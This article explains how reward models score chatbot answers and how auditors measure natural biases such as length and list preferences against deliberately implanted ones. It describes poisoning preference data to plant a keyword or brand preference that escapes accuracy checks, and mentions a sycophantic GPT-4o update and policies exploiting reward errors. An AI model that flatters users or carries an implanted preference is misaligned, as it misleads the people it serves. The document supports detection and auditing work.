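# Known biases of reward models as a baseline for detecting implanted preferences

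## What is a reward model, and how can it come to prefer the wrong things?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, as an estimate of how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models late in training, once a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. People, or language models standing in for them, compare answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

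Researchers have found reward models that give higher scores for things other than quality, such as list formatting, needless length or technical jargon. Someone who wanted a chatbot to promote a brand could deliberately add another such preference by corrupting the training data. An auditor who finds an odd preference therefore has to decide whether it arose by accident or was implanted, and the known biases are the obvious baseline for comparison.

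### From comparisons to scores

Developers train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on one collection of 80,000 pairs and another of 270,000, the larger of which was labelled by the language model GPT-4o. A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into one number, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

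Labels are not numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score(A) − score(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, d. If response A scores 3.2 and response B scores 2.2, then d = 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater would pick A. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

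Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit the labels. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes almost three times as hard to raise its score relative to the other, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly change it the most.

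Adding 10 to both scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because (score(A) + 10) − (score(B) + 10) equals score(A) − score(B). The same holds for any constant, even one that varies from prompt to prompt, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 5.8 means nothing by itself, and nobody can tell from the scores alone whether an answer about gardening is better than an answer about tax law. Only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so any measurement of a reward model's preferences has to use those differences.

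### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

The more important use is training. The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without it the policy tends to end up producing narrow, strange responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

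Zhao shows that, in the optimal solution to this trade-off, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. (The arbitrary constant cancels here too, since it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor.) This is why an auditor should care about small score differences. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main training runs. With that value, if the starting model would write two responses equally often and one scores 0.1 higher because it mentions some brand, the branded response is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other at the optimum. Real training only approximates that optimum, so the figure is a rough guide, but a score difference that looks negligible can still have a sizable effect on what the chatbot writes.

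### What a label leaves out

A label records which response a rater preferred, but not why. In Zhao's example, the preferred answer to a medical question is more cautious, while the rejected one is shorter but omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity, or how the same rater would judge two longer answers. The reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of such labels, and it can use any feature that helps predict the winner. If the better answers in the data also happen to contain more bullet points, the model learns to give higher scores to responses with bullet points, which is all it means to say that it "prefers" them.

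Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed that preference data can favour a keyword even when the model ranking the answers does not. They trained a language model so that, whenever the prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that did not, in roughly equal numbers. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Between versions of an answer with similar content, it picked the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the good answers contained the keyword, it appeared only in the chosen response in 41% of the resulting preference pairs, and only in the rejected response in 0.12%.

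A reward model trained on those pairs, none of which had falsified labels, scored the keyword version higher in 76.9% of 1,000 new pairs whose content was otherwise similar. Best-of-N selection with that reward model raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 20% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 16, and reinforcement learning raised it to 100%.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that conventional methods gained little from more comparisons, because the extra data reinforced their reliance on the same spurious features. A method that also used the rater's stated reason kept improving. Ordinary preference training for language models seldom uses such reasons.

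### Natural and implanted preferences

A natural preference arises from ordinary data and training, without anyone intending harm. Researchers call it spurious when the preferred feature doesn't make the response better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such preferences in 2,500 pairs of responses from a widely used training collection. When only one response in a pair had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. They may often have been right to, but the reward model is trained on their choices without their reasons, so it can learn to favor lists without learning when a list helps.

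A natural preference can also be for a single odd word. From late 2025 onwards, successive models behind ChatGPT mentioned goblins increasingly often in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI had not intended the reward to favor goblins, but in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

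An implanted preference is one that someone deliberately causes by corrupting the data or the training. An attacker might flip labels so that responses naming a brand are marked as better. A more careful attacker might contribute pairs in which a good answer names the brand and a poor answer does not, so that even someone who checked every pair would find no false label. Hahm and colleagues mixed keyword pairs of this second kind into ordinary human preference data and found that a share of 5% was enough for best-of-N selection to amplify the keyword.

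A reward model learns natural and implanted preferences in the same way. Some feature occurs more often in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, so the model learns to score responses with that feature higher. Implanted preferences differ from natural ones in cause and intent, but the finished reward model can have the same form in both cases.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, and the bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Sabotage could hardly have damaged the labels more, but the bug was accidental, so any preferences it produced count as natural.

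### The auditor's problem

A hypothetical auditor tests a reward model of unknown history on 1,000 counterfactual pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature, which here is whether the response names a certain lemonade. The prompts are questions such as what to bring to a picnic or what to serve at a child's birthday party. The response that names the lemonade scores higher in 65% of the pairs, and the auditor must decide whether somebody has tampered with the model.

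If the name made no difference, the auditor would expect about 500 wins, give or take 16, so chance is easy to rule out as the explanation for 650. With only 20 pairs, chance would be harder to rule out, because a win rate of 65% or higher (at least 13 wins) would come up by luck about 13% of the time.

The pairs themselves are more suspect. An answer that names a lemonade is a few words longer and more specific than one that says "something to drink". The reward model may score answers higher for length or concrete detail, and would do the same for any named drink. The auditor can check by replacing the lemonade with a rival brand or a made-up one. If answers with those names also win 64% of the time, the preference is not specific to the lemonade.

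Suppose the rivals win only half the time, so the preference really is for this brand. It would still be wrong to assume that 50% is the normal rate for this brand, because the lemonade may be famous, or it may appear in many of the well-written recipes that annotators liked. The auditor needs results on the same pairs from clean reward models, which are those that, as far as anyone knows, were not deliberately corrupted in training.

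The normal value can be above or below one half. Hahm and colleagues ran their keyword test on four public reward models, and all four favoured the responses without "AI", which makes the 76.9% of their own model stand out more. For list formatting, the normal value is well above one half. So 65% for the lemonade would be alarming if clean models gave 45%, but unremarkable if they gave 66%.

The size of the score gap matters as well as the number of pairs in which the lemonade wins. If two reward models both favour the lemonade in 650 pairs, or 65%, the one that favours it by a hundredth of a point will change a policy much less than the one that favours it by a full point.

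An unusual preference may still be unintended. The preference for goblins, for example, came from a poorly designed reward for playfulness. Scores can show that a preference is unusual but not that anyone intended it, so before calling the lemonade case tampering, the auditor would want to know where the preference pairs came from, who could edit them, and whether the pairs that mention lemonade cluster in one contributor's batch.

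### Why accuracy on test pairs does not settle it

Developers' standard check on a reward model is its accuracy on ordinary test pairs that it did not see in training, meaning the share of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. One might expect a corrupted model to do badly on this check.

An implanted preference may barely lower test accuracy, because few test pairs contain the feature that the attacker cared about. If 3 pairs in 1,000 name the lemonade in only one of the two responses, the implant can lower accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The drop will probably be smaller, because the lemonade response is the better one in some of those pairs, and there the implant favors the correct answer.

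Purpose-built benchmarks have the same gap. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties". Ties prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers, and the test penalises a reward model whose scores for those answers differ too much. These prompts come closest to the auditor's concern, but there are only 102 of them, and none of the six domains targets brands or causes.

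Even crude damage to the data barely lowers a reward model's accuracy. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10% of the pairs in a public dataset of human preferences, and test accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Random swaps differ from an implant because they push in no particular direction. But if one wrong label in ten lowers accuracy so little, a few hundred pairs about lemonade are unlikely to change it noticeably.

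Evaluations can miss a preference that arises naturally in training if none of them tests for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations before launch had generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy.

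## How is a preference measured with pairs of responses that differ in one feature?

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours a certain lemonade needs to know how much a response's score would change if the response named the lemonade and otherwise stayed the same. The average of that change over many responses is the reward shift. Statisticians call this kind of quantity an average treatment effect. Medical researchers can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, and the auditor similarly has only one version of each response. The auditor therefore has to estimate the other version's score or write that version.

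*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) compares three estimators of the reward shift. Here R(y) is the score of a response y to its prompt, add(y) is a rewrite of y that has the feature, and remove(y) is a rewrite that lacks it.

### Comparing responses that already exist

The cheapest method, the naive estimator, needs no rewriting:

naive estimate = (average R(y) over responses with the feature) − (average R(y) over responses without it)

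Responses with the feature usually differ from those without it in other ways too. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the gap in average score between positive and negative reviews includes the effect of the typos. The gap can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward model's scores. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the typos.

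The naive estimator also compares responses to different prompts, even though scores are only comparable within a prompt. Responses that mention lemonade mostly answer questions about picnics. An auditor who compared their scores with those of the rest of the dataset could mistake a difference between prompts for a large preference for lemonade.

### Writing the missing version

Comparing two versions of one response to one prompt avoids both problems. For some features, a fixed template is enough to produce the two versions. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward models treat hedging by putting either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the same answer. No language model rewrote the text, so nothing else could change by accident. The hedged version is still seven words longer, though, and no template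 can separate the effect of a hedge from the effect of the words that express it.

Changing one word in a sentence can require changing another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 240 pairs of sentences that differ in a pronoun. In 34 of them, using "they" also changed "was" to "were". One reward model preferred "they" to "she" in 76% of those pairs and in 54% of the rest, so part of its apparent gender preference comes from the verb.

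Tone and vagueness don't fit a template, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the response, with an instruction to change the feature and nothing else. The single-rewrite estimator averages the difference between each original and its rewrite:

single-rewrite difference = R(y) − R(remove(y)), if y has the feature

single-rewrite difference = R(add(y)) − R(y), if y lacks it

Language models are bad at changing only one feature of a response. When GPT-4o rewrote responses for the experiments by Reber and colleagues, it corrected typos almost every time, whatever feature it was told to change.

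Suppose such tidying raises a score by 0.3. The single-rewrite difference is then 0.3 too low for responses that originally had the feature and 0.3 too high for those that lacked it. These errors cancel if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy. They won't cancel for a brand name, because almost no ordinary response mentions the brand. Nearly every pair would compare an untouched original without the brand to a tidied rewrite with it, and the auditor would measure a preference of 0.3 for a brand that has no effect on the score.

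Researchers still use single rewrites where the direction of a preference matters less. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less dependent on superficial cues, compares a preferred response with versions that neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone. It measures the size of the score change and adds a penalty if the change reverses the preference. Because it uses absolute values, increases and decreases can't cancel, and the result measures how sensitive a reward model is but not the direction of its preference.

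### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, drops the original and compares two texts that have both passed through the rewriter:

1. The auditor labels each response as having the feature or lacking it.
2. A language model rewrites the response to switch the feature.
3. The language model rewrites the result to switch the feature back.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the auditor subtracts the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
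5. The auditor averages these differences.

In symbols:

RATE difference = R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y)), if y has the feature

RATE difference = R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))), if y lacks it

If the rewriter fixes typos every time, neither text contains any, so typos don't affect the difference between the two scores. The extra rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 on both rounds for 25,000 film reviews.

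The auditor can also average separately over responses that had the feature, which gives the effect of losing it, and responses that lacked it, which gives the effect of gaining it. These effects can differ substantially. For a suspected implant, the effect of gaining the feature matters more, because an attacker wants the policy to name the lemonade in answers that otherwise wouldn't.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE in that direction only. They had GPT-4o amplify a feature, such as jargon, in ordinary GPT-4o responses and then remove it. In every pair, therefore, the version with the feature is a first rewrite and the version without it is a second rewrite. If a second rewrite lowered scores by 0.1, perhaps because each rewrite loses some detail, this design would overstate every preference by 0.1. Running RATE in both directions, with groups of equal size, would cancel the error.

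### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if the side effects of rewriting meet two conditions. Their distribution must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that the rewriter is as likely to fix a typo or drop a detail when it inserts the feature as when it removes it. And their effect on the score must be additive:

R(y) = A(feature, fixed content) + B(side features)

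Suppose a response's reward is A + B, where A depends on the feature and on content the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and B depends on side features the rewriter may alter, such as grammar. Each RATE difference compares a rewrite that has the feature with one that lacks it, so it equals the difference in A plus the difference in B. Both B terms come from the same distribution, so they cancel on average and leave the reward shift caused by the feature. The remaining chance error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

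The direction of the rewrite matters if, for example, the rewriter calls the lemonade "refreshing" whenever it inserts the name and deletes the adjective whenever it removes the name. The adjective then appears only in the versions that name the lemonade, and in all of them. If the adjective raises the reward by 0.2 points, RATE gives a shift of 0.2 for the brand even if the brand has no effect on the reward, and adding more pairs doesn't correct the error.

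There is some evidence that removing a feature is harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini add or remove features in 50 response pairs, then rate each rewrite from 1 to 10 on how well it made the change and left the rest alone. With a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.38 and removals 7.97. When a language model first checked that the feature was present and located the passages that carried it, the averages rose to 9.60 and 9.32. These ratings suggest that an auditor can avoid most of the gap by locating the feature first, but they don't show what went wrong in the poorer removals or whether those flaws would affect a reward model's scores.

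The instructions can add asymmetries of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the length roughly the same when making a response more concrete, but not when making one vaguer. Their printed instruction for removing list structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This may be only a copying error in the appendix, but if they really used that instruction, GPT-4o was never told to remove the lists.

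Additivity fails if the value of a feature depends on the text around it. Suppose naming the lemonade is worth 0.5 points in a casual, misspelt answer and 0.1 in a polished one. The rewriter polishes everything, so RATE gives 0.1, which is too low for the casual originals. In one example from He and colleagues, cutting the padding from a chatty answer raised its score by 0.27, while adding padding to a concise answer to the same question lowered its score by 3.28. Strict additivity is hard to believe given this twelvefold difference, although these were single rewrites and the rewriting itself may explain part of it.

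The rewrites may not need to be perfect. *VoirDire* (2026), which is about language models as judges, divides the difference between the two responses in a pair into the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and noise. It concludes that checks on the rewrites need only keep the unintended parts small relative to the intended one. This is easier for a feature with a large effect, such as list formatting in some reward models, than for a brand name that moves the score by a tenth of a point, because a stray adjective could move it as much.

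### A test with a known answer

Reber and colleagues checked their method on a feature whose true effect they could be confident of. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They took reviews from IMDB, added typos only to the ones that start with a vowel, and scored them with a public reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. GPT-4o rewrote each review to change its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse, then rewrote the result to switch it back.

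Two of the reviews show how the estimators come apart:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | RATE difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

From these two reviews alone, the naive estimate of the vowel's effect is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, the single-rewrite estimate is −1.0, and the RATE estimate is −0.05. GPT-4o also repaired typos when it changed the opening, which raised the score by 2 points. The single-rewrite estimate compares the rewrite with the original, so it attributes those points to the vowel. RATE compares the first rewrite with a second one, which also has the typos repaired, so the effect of the repairs cancels. In the consonant review, GPT-4o also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend",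 and this cancels too because both rewrites contain the change.

The full dataset showed the same pattern. As the researchers raised the share of misspelt words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, making it seem increasingly harmful to start with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

They ran a second test with a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model, since length should hardly affect whether a classifier labels a review positive. Using about 9,000 IMDB reviews, they started with a sample in which half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long, and gradually changed it until all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate hardly changed. In a third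 test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM's scores. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on which responses they sampled. RATE's estimate again stayed much closer to constant than the naive one.

The typo test favours RATE because GPT-4o fixes typos when it rewrites in either direction, as the direction assumption requires. The test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for brand names or flattery. The choice of estimator matters in practice, because RATE found much smaller effects of length in real reward models than the naive estimator did.

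### Four ways to state the result

With d for the score difference in one pair (the version with the feature minus the version without it), researchers report some or all of the following:

raw shift = average of d

standardised shift = raw shift / standard deviation of the scores

win rate = share of pairs in which d is above 0

disagreement = share of pairs in which the reward model and most human raters prefer different versions

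The raw shift is measured in the reward model's own points, and the scale of those points can vary greatly between models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how far a change from male to female pronouns moved the score of sentences about various occupations. The average size of the effect was 26.975 points for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM. Because the scales differ, these figures don't show that Eurus is 13,000 times as biased. The female version's win rate, the share of pairs in which it scored higher, was about 65% with Eurus and 51% with ArmoRM.

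A shift of 0.1 in score would be huge in ArmoRM but negligible in a small reward model built on Google's Gemma 2, because the two models score on different scales. The sample responses that Reber and colleagues print for ArmoRM all score between 0.03 and 0.18. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the Gemma model to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. It gave about 4.6 to "LOVE" and less than −9 to the worst answers.

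Scales differ partly because developers train reward models for different objectives. ArmoRM combines 19 predicted ratings into one score. Even under the Bradley–Terry model, the penalty for a correctly ranked pair falls as the scores move apart, from 0.31 at a lead of 1 point to 0.05 at a lead of 3. A reward model that already ranks its training pairs correctly can therefore lower the penalty further just by widening the gaps between its scores.

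Multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant has no effect on the optimal policy if the developer multiplies the drift penalty β by the same constant. A raw shift in score is therefore informative only when compared with β or with the spread of the same model's scores. Dividing the shift by that spread gives the standardised shift, which Reber and colleagues report as Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size. Analysts have to say which spread they used, because the standard deviation of scores across different prompts includes variation in each prompt's arbitrary zero point, while the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs does not, and one can be several times as large as the other.

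Stretching the scores can't change the win rate either, because the win rate depends only on the sign of d. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the win rate "skew". Ghazaryan and Dönmez convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 at a win rate of 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.2 at 90%. Researchers also need to state how they count ties. ArmoRM gave identical scores in 15 of 240 pronoun pairs, so counting those ties for one side rather than the other changes the win rate by 6 points.

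Win rates are easy to confuse with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the feature version scores higher by any margin. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the predicted chance that a rater would pick the feature version in a single pair with a given score difference. Suppose the mean shift is 0.5 and d has a standard deviation of 1.0 across pairs. If the differences follow a normal distribution, zero lies half a standard deviation below the mean, so the win rate is 69%. For a pair with a difference of exactly 0.5, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%.

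| Mean shift | Standard deviation of d | Win rate, if d is normal | Bradley–Terry at the mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 54% | 62% |
| 5.0 | 10.0 | 69% | 99% |

The last row is the second with every score multiplied by ten. In a real example, the reward model that Hahm and colleagues trained on their keyword pairs gave responses with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and responses without it 5.23. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this raw shift of 0.61 into a predicted win rate of 65%, but the actual win rate was 76.9%. If the score differences were normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.8.

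The score differences may not be normally distributed. If naming the lemonade adds 10 points in one pair out of 20 and has no systematic effect in the rest, the mean shift is again 0.5, but the win rate is only about 52%. An auditor who looked only at win rates would probably miss this effect, so it's worth reporting both the mean shift and the win rate, and examining the largest differences one by one.

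None of these three measures shows whether the preference is a mistake, since readers may also like lists, and for good reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and counted how often the reward model disagreed with the majority, which they call miscalibration. Miscalibration can be high even when the win rates match. If a reward model and the human majority each prefer the version with the feature in 60 of 100 pairs, they may disagree on none of the pairs or on as many as 80.

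However, human majorities are noisy. After removing ties and three-way splits, the researchers had 85 to 98 pairs per feature. They scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a 2–1 vote. Three people choosing between the responses at random would average 75% on that scale, or slightly less if some of them voted for a tie. Actual agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, so the majority on any one of those pairs may be little better than a coin flip. Even an excellent reward model would then disagree with it about half the time. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the researchers rated those pairs themselves.

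### How many pairs are enough

The standard error of a win rate p from n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 pairs and an observed win rate of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 50% to 70%. So 100 pairs are barely enough to distinguish a 60% preference from no preference. At the same win rate, the interval is 55% to 65% with 400 pairs and 57% to 63% with 1,000.

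The standard error of the mean shift is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of the number of pairs. In the example with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is five standard errors from zero. The corresponding win rate of 69% is only about four standard errors from 50%. When the differences are roughly normal, detecting a preference takes fewer pairs with the mean shift than with the win rate, because the win rate ignores the size of each difference.

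An auditor must compare a suspect model with reference models, which takes more data than measuring one model. If two models each have a win rate near 60% on their own sets of 100 pairs, the 95% margin on the difference is almost 14 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop them favouring lists, and the win rate fell by 10 points, with an interval from a fall of 20.2 to a rise of 0.2. Their calculation treats the results before and after retraining as independent samples. If both versions scored the same pairs, a paired calculation would probably have narrowed the interval.

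Fewer pairs are enough when the signal is strong. *SteerRM* (2026), which searches reward models for internal components that respond to formatting, found its results noticeably less stable with 50 pairs but about as good with 100 as with its usual 500. Finding a component that responds to formatting is easier than determining whether a brand is preferred 55% or 60% of the time.

All these formulas assume independent pairs, and ten lemonade pairs built from one picnic question are not independent. Ghazaryan and Dönmez handled this by bootstrapping, or recomputing the result on thousands of random resamples of the data. When several comparisons shared a sentence template, they resampled those comparisons together.

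They also found errors that no formula for sampling error accounts for. Rescoring identical texts with a different batch size, which should make no difference, reversed between 2% and 20% of the pronoun comparisons, depending on the reward model. The score gaps in those pairs were so small that rounding error could reverse them.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When an explicit instruction to complete the sentence came before the same pronoun pairs, one model's win rate for "she" over "he" rose from 27% to 39%. Testing more pairs in the original format would not have revealed this effect, so an auditor should ask the lemonade questions in several formats before trusting any single figure.

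## How strongly do reward models favour long answers and lists?

Most reward models favour lists, and so do people. In one set of controlled pairs, both preferred the more structured version about nine times in ten. The preference for length is weaker and depends on the model. Four reward models trained on the same data scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, but several newer ones give a correct maths solution a lower score when it is padded, sometimes lower than a wrong solution. An auditor can expect most clean models to favour lists, but not necessarily long answers.

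### The two main studies

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, version 0.2 of a collection by Skywork, a developer of open reward models, so comparing them shows little about how preferences vary with training data. The researchers also tested three language models as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A judge reads two responses and names the better one without scoring them.

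The researchers tested each feature with 100 queries. For length, lists and jargon, they used one-sentence English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about language-processing research and generated 22 similar ones. Three people voted on each pair of answers. The researchers voted on the pairs for vagueness, and online workers in the United States and Britain voted on the rest.

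Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so they needed no human votes. Three of the models come from Skywork's later V2 series, and Malik and colleagues trained a fourth alongside RewardBench 2. The fifth is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 is 26%, compared with 70% to 89% for the others. No reward model appears in both studies, although Skywork's "v0.2" and "V2" have similar names.

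### A modest preference for length

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result, each time with an instruction to change nothing else. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. With 89 usable pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so this is barely distinguishable from no preference. The models differed more clearly from people, whose majority vote favoured the longer version in only 30 of the 89 pairs (33.7%). The vote on any single pair was unreliable, but the overall share is three standard errors below half.

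A longer answer also has to contain extra content. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds jogging, cycling and a daily minimum of 30 minutes, so a reward model that preferred it might be responding to those details rather than to its length.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the winning answers in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. The longer answers may have won because longer answers often cover more ground or come from better chatbots. When length was close to the only difference, people chose the shorter version two times out of three.

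The same confusion can inflate estimates for reward models. Reber and colleagues compared the naive estimator with RATE on several leading public reward models, none newer than 2024. RATE's estimates for length were so much smaller that the researchers think "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also tested OffsetBias, a version of the reward model FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, including length bias. The retraining reduced length bias less by RATE's estimate than by the naive one.

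Eight randomly sampled answers that the paper prints, with ArmoRM's scores, show how such a gap can arise. They come from ELI5, a collection of lay explanations from Reddit. Four of the originals count as long and four as short. The three estimators give these average effects for length:

| Estimator | Long minus short, in ArmoRM's points |
|---|---|
| Naive | 0.014 |
| Single rewrite | 0.019 |
| RATE | 0.002 |

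Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one example illustrates the effect of length. A short, untidy answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.163. Length therefore accounts for about a quarter of the 0.040 gain, and the rest presumably came from the tidying.

The 60.1% win rate, which also comes from double rewrites, doesn't contradict this result, because a tiny shift is enough to win 60% of pairs if it is fairly consistent. Bharadwaj and colleagues report no average score differences, so their paper doesn't show how many points the extra length was worth.

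Reward models of that generation also differed a good deal from one another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split the pairs in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by whether the better response was the longer one. FsfairX ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For the smallest of the four models that Bharadwaj's team tested, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%. Both models scored the same pairs, so even if those with a longer correct answer are easier, that can hardly explain why one model has a gap of 17 points and the other a gap of less than 1. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, saw a similar spread across 33 reward models when they subtracted the part of the score that length predicts. The change in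 accuracy ranged from −1.0 to +9.2 points.

### Newer models can penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested length on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at 477 words on average. If length had no effect, a reward model would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one as often after the rewrite as before.

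The first two columns below give the share of problems in which it did so. The other two give correlations between length and score.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 |
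| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 |

When the solutions are short, the DeBERTa model does no better than chance at picking the correct one. Padding the correct solution raises its success rate to 83.7%, which reflects only a preference for length. The same padding lowers the success rates of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points. The largest drop is for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model from Malik and colleagues, which falls from 81% to 56%.

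Fein's team attributes the reversal to the developers of the newer models, who had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbose answers and seem to have overcorrected. A correct solution that takes 477 words where 171 would do may deserve a somewhat lower score, but it should not score below a wrong one.

The size of the penalty is uncertain. The researchers describe checking the short solutions for correctness, but not the long rewrites. If the Llama model made errors while padding its work, some of the lost points were deserved. The test also uses only a single rewrite, so the penalty includes any side effects of the rewriting.

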